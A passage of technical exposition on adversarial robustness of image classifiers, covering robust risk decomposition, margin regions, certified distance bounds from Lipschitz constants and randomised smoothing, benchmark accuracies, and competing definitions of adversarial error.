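The decomposition also applies to published accuracy figures. Natural error is 100% minus the ordinary accuracy, and boundary error is the ordinary accuracy minus the accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, includes an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under attack within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its natural error is 5.22% and its boundary error is 94.78%, so every image it labels correctly lies in its margin region. The top-ranked network has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and an accuracy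 under attack of 73.71%, so its natural error is 6.32% and its boundary error is 19.97%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports mean accuracies of 87.49% and 53.44% across 98 robust models from the same leaderboard, which give a mean natural error of 12.51% and a mean boundary error of 34.05%. For these robust models, too, most of the robust risk comes from images that they label correctly before perturbation.

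Error rates under attack are lower bounds on the robust error, so these boundary errors are lower bounds too. One network on the leaderboard has an ordinary accuracy of 79.28%. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, but only 7.40% under a different attack. This raised the estimate of its boundary error from 60.78% to 71.88%, while its natural error stayed at 20.72%.

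Work on training still concentrates on correctly labelled points near the boundary. *Robust Alignment* (2026) selects images whose predicted class an attack can change within a tenth of the usual radius, 0.8/255 instead of 8/255. Varying the size of the perturbations applied to these images during training changed the network's accuracy but not its robustness.

### Equal probabilities, different robust risks

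Robust risk depends on the overlap between err_h and mar_h, so P(err_h) and P(mar_h) are not enough to calculate it. They are not even enough to decide which of two classifiers is more robust, as Ashtiani and colleagues prove with a seven-point example.

The paper lists the perturbation sets individually, but the same sets arise if the seven points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13 and 21, with r = 1. Points 1 and 3 are then within distance r of 2, points 11 and 13 are within distance r of 12, and 21 has no other point within distance r. The true label is 0 everywhere. The classifier h₁ outputs 1 at 2 and 3 and 0 elsewhere, while h₂ outputs 1 at 12 and 13 and 0 elsewhere.

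The error region of h₁ consists of 2 and 3. Its margin region consists of 1 and 2, which h₁ labels differently. Point 3 is not in the margin region, because the ball around 3 contains only 2 and 3, and h₁ gives both the same wrong label. Similarly, h₂ has the error region {12, 13} and the margin region {11, 12}.

Under the first distribution, P¹, point 2 has probability 1/3, points 11, 12, 13 and 21 have probability 1/6 each, and points 1 and 3 never occur. Under P¹, h₁ errs only on point 2, which is also the only point of its margin region that occurs, so its error and margin regions overlap completely. h₂ errs on 12 and 13, and its margin region covers 11 and 12, so only point 12 is in both. The second distribution, P², exchanges the roles of points 1, 2, 3 and points 11, 12, 13. Point 12 has probability 1/3, points 1, 2, 3 and 21 have probability 1/6 each, and points 11 and 13 never occur.

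| Distribution | Classifier | P(err) | P(mar) | Overlap | Boundary error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P¹ | h₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| P¹ | h₂ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| P² | h₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| P² | h₂ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

A learner that knows only the error and margin probabilities, even exactly, gets the same four numbers under P¹ and P², so it cannot tell whether to choose h₁, which is better under P¹, or h₂, which is better under P². Ashtiani and colleagues point out that the learner could avoid this problem by estimating the probability of each of the seven points. The example therefore rules out only methods that use the error and margin probabilities alone.

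The difficulty remains even when some classifier in the class makes no errors and another has a margin region of probability zero. Ashtiani and colleagues show this by adding an eighth point, which has probability zero but lies within reach of the isolated one. They halve the probabilities of the first six points, so the isolated point has probability 7/12. A classifier that outputs 1 only at the new point has zero standard risk, but its margin region has probability 7/12, so its robust risk is also 7/12. A classifier that always outputs 1 has an empty margin region but is always wrong. The best choice is still h₁ or h₂. One has robust risk 1/6 and the other 1/4, but which one is better depends on the distribution, and knowing the error and margin probabilities is still not enough to tell.

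These examples change the input distribution and keep the labels fixed, but changing the labels alone can also change the overlap. Let h switch at 0.6, with r = 0.05 and x uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that P(mar_h) = 0.10, and suppose that the labels disagree with h on an interval of length 0.10. If this interval is [0.55, 0.65), it coincides with the margin region and the robust risk is 0.10. If it is [0.2, 0.3), it is disjoint from the margin region and the robust risk is 0.20. The classifier, input distribution and error rate are the same in both cases, so they cannot be distinguished using unlabelled inputs alone, however many are available.

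### What unlabelled inputs can show

Whether x lies in the margin region depends only on the predictions of h within U(x), so for a fixed classifier, the fraction of unlabelled inputs in its margin region estimates P(mar_h). With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is at most half a percentage point. Estimating P(mar_h) for every classifier in H at once may require far more inputs, depending on the VC dimension of the margin class, the collection of all their margin regions. Standard risk, the overlap and boundary error all depend on the label y, so unlabelled inputs alone do not determine them.

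Estimating P(mar_h) also requires deciding whether a given x is in the margin region. For half-planes and ℓ1 balls in the plane, Ashtiani and colleagues show that five queries are enough, one at x and one at each corner of the ball. If a straight boundary cuts off part of the square, it cuts off at least one corner, so x is in the margin region exactly when some corner gets a different label from x. No finite set of queries is enough for a disc, because for any such set, a straight line can cut off a thin slice of the disc that contains none of the query points.

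Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, avoid the overlap by using the sum as an upper bound:

R_U(h) ≤ P(mar_h) + P(err_h).

They call the first term stability and reduce it with unlabelled inputs, and they use labelled examples to control the second. The bound exceeds the robust risk by the probability of the overlap, which is at most the standard risk. For a classifier with a standard risk of 1%, the bound is therefore at most one percentage point too high. It is less useful when errors are common. In the seven-point example it equals 2/3 for both classifiers under both distributions, although their robust risks differ.

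If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, its error and margin regions both have probability zero. A learner can then use labelled examples to eliminate classifiers with many errors and unlabelled inputs to eliminate those with a large margin region. For any remaining classifier, the probabilities of the two regions have a small sum, so its robust risk is small however much the regions overlap.

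Unlabelled inputs can also help with the overlap if an accurate classifier g supplies the labels. The robust loss of h against g's labels differs from its true robust loss only on examples that g mislabels. If g has a standard risk of 2%, the two robust risks differ by at most two percentage points. Ashtiani and colleagues use this when some member of the class has zero standard risk. They learn an accurate g from labelled examples, then choose the h with the lowest robust risk against g's labels. To do this, the learner must know how often an input is in the margin region of h and also gets different labels from h and g. In the eight-point example, the classifier without errors could serve as g, and knowing these probabilities would be enough to choose between h₁ and h₂.

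Zhai and colleagues give a case where one label is enough. Inputs with d features come from two normally distributed clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin, and the label depends on the cloud. Without unlabelled inputs, the number of labelled examples needed for small robust risk over ℓ∞ balls grows almost as fast as √d for some such problems. Zhai and colleagues find the direction along which unlabelled inputs spread out most and place a linear boundary at right angles to it. Swapping the labels of the two sides would leave the margin region unchanged, so unlabelled data cannot determine which side gets which label, and a single labelled example decides this. If the number of unlabelled inputs is at least proportional to d, this classifier has, with high probability, a robust risk of at most 1% for radii up to 1/2.

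The saving in labels generally depends on whether some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) prove in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* that if one does, enough unlabelled inputs can make the number of labels needed arbitrarily smaller. If none does, they prove that coming within ε of the best robust risk in the class is still subject to a known lower bound on the number of labels needed without unlabelled inputs.

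## Distance to the decision boundary and how it is bounded

Whether an input lies in the margin region depends on the radius r. The distance margin replaces this yes-or-no answer with a number for each input:

ρ_h(x) = inf ‖z − x‖ over all z with h(z) ≠ h(x).

The infimum, written inf, is the greatest lower bound of these distances. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) calls the same quantity the decision boundary distance. A constant classifier gives every point the same label, so its distance margin is infinite everywhere.

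An input x lies in the margin region at radius r if its distance margin is less than r, and outside it if its distance margin is greater than r. When the two are equal, x lies in the region only if a differently labelled point sits at exactly that distance. For example, if a classifier outputs 0 below 0.6 and 1 from 0.6 upwards, and r = 0.05, the inputs 0.55 and 0.65 both have a distance margin of 0.05. The first lies in the margin region, because the point 0.6 has label 1. The second does not, because the points labelled 0 come arbitrarily close to 0.6 without reaching it. This edge case rarely matters, because it disappears for open balls, and if the inputs have a probability density, those at distance exactly r have probability zero.

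### Scores and distances

The word "margin" also refers to a score. With labels −1 and +1 and a score f, the functional margin of an example is y·f(x), which is positive when f(x) has the same sign as y. Bertolace and colleagues call it the confidence margin and interpret |f(x)| as the classifier's confidence. The geometric margin is a distance in the input space, and for a correctly labelled input it equals the distance margin. Multiplying f by ten multiplies every functional margin by ten but does not move the decision boundary, so a large score does not by itself mean that an input is far from the boundary.

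*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks around one CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary network, the top class scored 10.2 higher than the next, but this lead fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The second network is designed so that its scores change only slowly as the input changes, and its prediction was guaranteed to stay the same up to a distance of about 0.24.

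To convert a score into a distance, one needs to know how fast the score can change. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, this is easy to calculate. Moving x by v changes the score by w·v. The largest value of w·v over all v of size at most 1 is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*. A change of size r can therefore lower or raise the score by up to r‖w‖*, and some change of that size achieves this. The score reaches zero when r‖w‖* = |f(x)|, so

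distance margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

The dual norm of the weight vector w is the most an adversary can change the score w·x with a perturbation of norm at most 1. Under ℓ∞, the adversary can move every feature by the full amount in the direction that helps, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Under ℓ1, the adversary does best to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is that absolute weight. Under ℓ2, the best perturbation is parallel to w, so the dual norm is the ordinary length of w.

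For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the score is 7, and the distances are as follows.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Distance margin | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.75 | (1, −0.75) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 1.0 | (0, 0) |

The ℓ1 distance is the largest because the ℓ1 ball is the smallest of the three at equal radius, so it needs the largest radius to reach the boundary. With many features, the distances differ much more. If each of 784 pixels has weight 0.1 and the score is again 7, the distance is 70 in ℓ1, 2.5 in ℓ2 and about 0.09 in ℓ∞.

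### Robust risk as a distribution function

The distance margin ignores the true label, so robust risk needs a slightly different distance. Let d_h(x, y) be the infimum of the distances from x to the points that h does not label y. It is zero if h mislabels x, and it equals the distance margin if h labels x correctly. Apart from the edge case above, the robust loss at radius r is 1 exactly when d_h(x, y) ≤ r, and therefore

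R_r(h) = P(d_h(x, y) ≤ r).

Robust risk as a function of r is thus the cumulative distribution function of this distance. Its value at r = 0 is the standard risk, and its increase from 0 to r is the boundary error at radius r.

If inputs are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the true label changes at 0.5, and h switches at 0.6, then inputs from 0.5 up to 0.6 have distance 0. Inputs below 0.5 have distance 0.6 − x, which is more than 0.1 and at most 0.6. Inputs from 0.6 upwards have distance x − 0.6, which is at most 0.4. The slope of the risk curve therefore changes at r = 0.1 and r = 0.4.

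The average of d_h, or mean robustness, follows from the same curve. A non-negative number d equals the integral of 1[d > r] over all r from 0 upwards, because the integrand is 1 until r reaches d and 0 afterwards. Averaging over the data gives

E[d_h] = ∫ P(d_h > r) dr = ∫ (1 − R_r(h)) dr, for r from 0 to infinity.

In the example, the integral is 0.085 over radii from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.02 from 0.4 to 0.6. The total is 0.255, which is the average distance an adversary has to move an input to obtain a wrong label. The classifier that always predicts 0 mislabels half of the inputs, but its mean robustness is infinite because no perturbation can make it mislabel the other half.

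The mean distance also does not show how the distances vary. If one classifier has distance 0.1 at every input and another has distance 0 at half the inputs and 0.2 at the other half, both have mean distance 0.1. But the first classifier's robust risk is 0 at r = 0.05 and 1 at r = 0.15, while the second's is 0.5 at both radii.

### Maximum-margin classifiers

A linear classifier makes no robust errors on a training sample at radius r if it labels every example correctly with a distance margin above r. The maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest distance margin over the sample as large as possible, achieves this for the largest r. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) therefore describes it as the most robust linear separator. In the example with one class between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3, the maximum-margin classifier is the threshold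 at 1.5, with a margin of 0.5.

In more than one dimension, the boundary with the largest margin can depend on the norm. Suppose the sample has one example at (0, 0) and another, with the opposite label, at (2, 1). For ℓ2 the best boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them, with a margin of 1.12. For ℓ∞ it is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1, with a margin of 1. The perpendicular bisector has an ℓ∞ margin of only 0.83.

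A support vector machine minimises the sum of the hinge losses, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), plus a penalty c‖w‖*, where c is a constant. The penalty is usually justified as a way to prevent overfitting. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that, if no hyperplane separates the classes, the penalised sum is also the worst-case total hinge loss when an adversary can move the training inputs by amounts that add up to at most c. Moving one input by s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖*, so all the moves together raise the total by at most c‖w‖*. The adversary can reach this bound by moving a single misclassified example by c, and there is always such an example because the classes cannot be separated. The adversary in robust risk is stronger, since it can move every input by up to r instead of dividing a fixed total among them.

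Finding a large margin can take much longer than finding a separator. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* studies linear classification with logistic regression, which minimises a smooth surrogate loss. Plain gradient descent eventually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, but it may need exponentially many steps to reach a given margin. Adversarial training, which computes each gradient on perturbed inputs, needs only polynomially many. Perturbed inputs alone do not guarantee this speed. If the learner may choose, at each round, any classifier that fits all the original and perturbed examples so far, it can keep choosing one with a small margin for exponentially many rounds in high dimensions.

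A simpler algorithm, the perceptron, shows why the combination works. It starts with w = 0 and, whenever it misclassifies an example, adds y times the input to w. The adversarial version replaces each input with its worst perturbation within ℓ2 distance r, both when checking for a mistake and when updating w. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and some unit vector u separates them, without a constant term, with margin γ > r. Each correction increases w·u by at least γ − r and the squared length of w by at most (1 + r)². Since w·u is at most the length of w, T corrections give T(γ − r) ≤ (1 + r)√T, so T is at most ((1 + r)/(γ − r))². For γ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, this bound is 441. When the algorithm stops, no perturbation of size at most r can change the label of any training example, so the margin is at least r.

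### Certifying a classifier by queries

The formula for the distance requires w, which a customer who can only query someone else's classifier for labels does not have. Ashtiani and colleagues call a class certifiable if, for every classifier in the class and every data distribution, a limited number of such queries is enough to estimate the robust risk to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

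Half-planes are certifiable for ℓ1 balls, because five queries, at the input and the four corners of its ball, determine the robust loss on an example. The average loss over a random sample then estimates the robust risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 18,445 labelled examples and 92,225 queries are enough to estimate the robust risk to within ε = 0.01 with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.95.

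With ℓ2 balls, no finite number of queries is enough to determine the robust risk. The disc around x has infinitely many tangent lines, and any query point lies on at most two of them, so some tangent line contains no query point. Shifting this line slightly toward x or slightly away from x gives two decision boundaries with the same answers to every query, but only the first puts x in the margin region. If the distribution gives x probability 1, the robust risk is 1 for the first boundary and 0 for the second. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because a fixed number of binary answers can lead to only finitely many different queries.

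In line with the dual norms, the most effective ℓ1 change always runs along one of the axes, while the most effective ℓ2 change follows w, which can point in any direction.

Ashtiani and colleagues generalise the corners to witness sets, which are points whose labels determine, for every classifier in the class, whether x is in its margin region. A finite witness set exists if the perturbation set has only finitely many smallest pieces that a classifier can label differently from the rest. For half-planes, these pieces are the four corners of the ℓ1 square, but they include every point on the circle when the perturbation set is a disc. A low VC dimension does not guarantee a finite witness set. For example, the classifiers that output 1 at a single point of the plane have VC dimension 1, but no finite number of queries can rule out that this point is in the ball. Allowing some slack in the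 radius helps with half-planes and discs, but it does not make this class certifiable.

### Upper bounds from attacks

For neural networks, there is no simple formula for the distance to the decision boundary, even if the weights are known. Marro and Lombardi consider ReLU networks, which combine weighted sums with the function max(0, t), on inputs stored with fixed precision. They prove that deciding whether such a network changes its prediction anywhere in a given ℓ∞ ball is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. In practice, researchers compute lower and upper bounds on the distance.

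If an attack finds a point z with h(z) ≠ h(x), then ‖z − x‖ is an upper bound on the distance margin at x. The bound is valid however the attack works, but it may be far above the true margin if the attack searches badly.

Marro and Lombardi measured how much attacks overestimate the distance to the decision boundary by comparing them with an exact solver on about 2,250 test images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They used three small network architectures per dataset, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and trained each in three ways. For each image, they took the smallest ℓ∞ distance at which any of seven attacks, one of which only added random noise, found a point with a different label. With strong attack settings, this distance was on average 4.09% too high on MNIST and 2.21% too high on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.65% and 2.04% with faster settings.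 The strong attacks came within 1/255 of the exact distance for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. A straight-line fit could also predict the exact distance from the attack estimate almost perfectly.

These averages leave out the 12% of MNIST and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver did not find the exact distance. The networks were also far from the best available, since the ordinarily trained ones classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Attacks can be much less reliable on large networks with unusual defences. For example, a new attack more than halved the measured accuracy of one RobustBench network.

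Marro and Lombardi also propose using the distance at prediction time. Their method, Counter-Attack, attacks each incoming input and withholds the label if it finds a differently labelled point within distance r. If an adversary has moved x to a differently labelled point z within distance r, then x is a differently labelled point within r of z, so an exact search will flag z. It will also flag every unperturbed input in the margin region, so the method is practical only if that region has a small probability.

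### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

A failed attack does not show that the distance is large. A lower bound has to cover every point in the ball, including those nobody tried, and the usual way to obtain one is to limit how fast the score can change. A score f is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖ for all x and z. If h predicts the sign of f and z has a different label from x, the score must have changed by at least |f(x)| between them. Hence L‖x − z‖ ≥ |f(x)|, and

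distance margin ≥ |f(x)| / L.

For a linear score, the smallest valid L is ‖w‖*, and with this L the bound equals the distance. For other scores, the bound is usually less than the distance, because a score that changes at rate L somewhere may change more slowly between x and the boundary.

With more than two classes, a network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. M(x) is the lead of the top score over the second. Brau and colleagues give the lower bound M(x)/(L·2^(1/q)) on the distance from x to the decision boundary. The ℓp norm measures both the inputs and the list of scores, L is the Lipschitz constant of the function from inputs to the full list of scores, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor 2^(1/q) is the dual norm of (1, −1), the weights that turn two scores into their difference, and it equals √2 when p = 2.

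If the Lipschitz constant L is known, calculating the bound takes a single run of the network. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L, but it is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but each layer has constant 2 and the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the guaranteed distance is about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

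One solution is to build the network from layers that have Lipschitz constant 1 and shrink distances as little as possible. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input, preserve ℓ2 lengths, so products of them still have constant exactly 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to two billion parameters while keeping the weight matrices orthogonal at every step. Their networks mix information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting values, which also preserves length. Brau and colleagues point out that even with a small constant, the training loss has to reward a large lead, or the guarantees will be valid but close to zero. They also note that standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and that nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

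A guarantee proved for real numbers can also fail in a program that rounds them. Brau and colleagues describe an exploit of one certifier, which reported guarantees for 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although more than the remaining 1.58% of images had adversarial examples within that radius. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, is another risk because it approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore gives too small an L and too large a guaranteed distance.

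### Lower bounds from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier f, even one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. It constructs a new classifier g, which outputs the class that f most often gives when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every feature of x. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the most and second most frequent classes, and let Φ⁻¹(p) be the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The prediction of g is then constant within ℓ2 distance

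(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is another Lipschitz bound. Averaging over noise smooths out sudden changes in f, and for any f, Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as x moves. The same holds for Φ⁻¹(p_B), so the difference between the two changes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing this difference by 2/σ gives the radius.

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is positive only if p_A exceeds one half. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the same condition for certifying predictions in general. For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if p_A = 0.9 and 1.16 if p_A = 0.99.

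For a linear classifier, smoothing recovers the exact distance. With w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and σ = 1, the noise adds a normal variable with standard deviation 5 to the score of 7, so the label stays the same with probability Φ(1.4), or about 0.92. The radius is then Φ⁻¹(Φ(1.4)) = 1.4.

For a network, p_A must be estimated by running f on many noisy copies of x, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, one can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the noisy images harder to classify. Some methods therefore first remove the noise with a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*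 (2025) reduces the errors that the diffusion model introduces, and raised the certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. Its average certified radius reached 2.886 with σ = 1. This average counts mislabelled images as zero, so it is a lower estimate of the mean robustness of g.

### Robust accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy is one minus robust risk. On a given set of test images, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed distance of at least r to the decision boundary, and it is a lower bound if the certificate is sound. The table lists recent results of both kinds. Its certificates all come from Lipschitz constants rather than randomised smoothing, so they are not records for certified accuracy in general. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025),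 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained transformers on a mixture of real images and images from a diffusion model, and Bunzel surveyed 186 robust models from RobustBench. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Images | Norm and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence | Source |
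|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% | AutoAttack | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% | AutoAttack | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Certificate | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Certificate | Hu and colleagues |
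| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | Certificate | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Certificate | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Certificate | Hu and colleagues |

RobustBench places a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack above one with 75.28%, because it ranks networks by their lowest accuracy under any known attack.

Rows with different norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The certificate at ℓ2 radius 108/255 (about 0.42) therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2/255. The ℓ2 rows for CIFAR-10 are easier to compare. Accuracy under attack is 86.06% at radius 0.5, while the accuracy certified from a Lipschitz constant is 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. These are different networks, so the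 30-point gap combines the looseness of the certificates, the accuracy lost by restricting the architecture, and any adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

More training data has raised both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, but training takes increasing amounts of computation. Brau and colleagues report that training the CIFAR-10 network with about 74% accuracy under attack took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Extrapolating from smaller runs, its developers expect robust accuracy to level off at about 90%, and estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Each doubling of the training set adds about five percentage points to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

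## Three answers to when a perturbed input counts as an error

All the accuracies above count a prediction on a perturbed image as correct if it matches the label of the original image. Other conventions exist, and they can reverse the order of two classifiers. Suppose a labelling function c gives every input one true label, and an adversary moves x to a point z in U(x). Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(z) with. It can be the original prediction h(x), the true label c(x) of the original input, or the true label c(z) of the perturbed input. The corresponding risks are

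prediction-change risk = P(there is z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ h(x)),

constant-in-the-ball risk = P(there is z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ c(x)),

exact-in-the-ball risk = P(there is z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ c(z)).

Prediction-change risk is the probability of the margin region, and constant-in-the-ball risk is the robust risk R_U(h) for a fixed labelling function. Exact-in-the-ball risk is the probability that an adversary can move x into the error region, where h and c disagree. The terms "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball" come from Gourdeau and colleagues, while Diochnos and colleagues use "corrupted instance" and "error region". Despite its name, "constant in the ball" requires more than that h give all of U(x) the same label, because that label must also be correct for x.

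Liu (2026) warns in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* that authors often confuse these definitions, so some published claims appear to contradict each other when they concern different quantities.

### Values on the threshold example

In the example on the line, x is uniform between 0 and 1, the true label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and r = 0.05. The table gives the risks of three classifiers.

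| Classifier | Standard risk | Prediction change | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Switches at 0.5, like the true label | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The classifier h that switches at 0.6 has the margin region [0.55, 0.65) and a robust loss of 1 from 0.5 up to 0.65, as before. Exact-in-the-ball risk also counts the inputs from 0.45 up to 0.5. Their robust loss is 0, because their label is 0 and h outputs 0 everywhere in their balls. But an adversary can push them to 0.5 or beyond, where the true label is 1 and h still outputs 0.

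The definition also determines which classifier is best. Prediction-change risk is lowest for a constant classifier. Among threshold classifiers, constant-in-the-ball risk is lowest, at 0.10, for every threshold from 0.45 to 0.55. Exact-in-the-ball risk is zero only at 0.5, and it jumps to 0.10 + |a − 0.5| for a threshold a close to but different from 0.5. At a = 0.501, standard risk is 0.001 but exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.101, because an adversary can move any input between 0.45 and 0.55 into the interval between 0.5 and 0.501, where h is wrong.

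### When the definitions agree

If h(x) = c(x), the conditions h(z) ≠ h(x) and h(z) ≠ c(x) are the same, so x counts towards prediction-change risk exactly when it counts towards constant-in-the-ball risk. If c is constant on U(x), then c(z) = c(x) for every z in U(x), so x counts towards constant-in-the-ball risk exactly when it counts towards exact-in-the-ball risk. When both assumptions hold with probability 1, the three risks are equal.

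This argument applies to each input separately, so it also gives bounds when the assumptions fail for some inputs. The prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball risks differ by at most the standard risk. The constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risks differ by at most the probability that the true label changes somewhere in U(x). For the classifier that switches at 0.6, both bounds are 0.10 and both differences are 0.05.

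Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the three definitions nearly equivalent in practice, because good classifiers are usually right and small perturbations almost never change what an image shows. The top-ranked RobustBench network provides a rough check of the first reason. Under the known attacks, its constant-in-the-ball risk is 26.29%, the sum of its natural error and its boundary error. Its prediction-change risk is at least the boundary error, 19.97%, and at most 26.29%, depending on how many misclassified images lie in the margin region.

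When the true label changes inside the ball, neither the constant-in-the-ball risk nor the exact-in-the-ball risk bounds the other. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the true label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and r = 0.2. A classifier that always outputs 0 has constant-in-the-ball risk 0. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.25, because an adversary can move the quarter of inputs from 0.3 up to points with true label 1. The true labelling function has constant-in-the-ball risk 0.25 and exact-in-the-ball risk 0. If the perturbation is noise that corrupts a record, always answering 0 is better, because every original input has label 0. If the perturbation produces a new input that deserves its own label, the true labelling function is better.

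### The case for and against prediction change

Prediction-change risk requires neither labels nor a labelling function, so it is the only one of the three that a user can check for a new input whose true label is unknown. Certificates from Lipschitz constants and randomised smoothing guarantee only that the prediction stays the same within some distance. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, observe that researchers usually define robustness at a single point by prediction change, but use the label of the original input when they report accuracy under attack.

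The drawback is that accuracy plays no part, so a constant classifier gets a perfect result. For a classifier that is wrong more often than right, stability can even lower its accuracy on perturbed inputs. Liu studies this for a fixed perturbation of each input instead of the worst one. Let A be the accuracy on the original inputs and S the probability that the prediction survives the perturbation. With two labels, a wrong prediction becomes right when it changes, so if the perturbation changes right and wrong predictions equally often, the accuracy afterwards is

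A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S).

With A = 0.9, raising S from 0.6 to 0.9 raises this accuracy from 0.58 to 0.82. With A = 0.4, the same change lowers it from 0.48 to 0.42. Liu states the formula for data and predictions that are balanced between the classes, but balance alone does not guarantee that the perturbation affects right and wrong predictions equally.

### The case for and against constant in the ball

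Evaluating the constant-in-the-ball loss on a labelled example requires only the label and the predictions of h in the ball, which is why Wang et al. and Liu prefer this definition. It also makes sense when the input does not determine the label, because it compares h(z) with the label that came with x.

The weakness of the constant-in-the-ball risk is that it may be high even for the true labelling function. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, which label a string of bits by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of these bits changes the label, so every Hamming ball of radius 1 contains strings with both labels, and the true function has risk 1 under every distribution. If the two labels are equally common, a classifier that always outputs 0 has risk 1/2. Minimising this risk would therefore favour the constant classifier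 over the true function.

Parity is an extreme case, but some of the same difficulty appears wherever the classes come close together. If the balls around two differently labelled inputs share a point z, h(z) can match only one of the labels. Zero risk is therefore possible only if such balls never overlap, except around inputs of probability zero. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that in a bounded input space, only constant classifiers can have zero risk once the radius is large enough.

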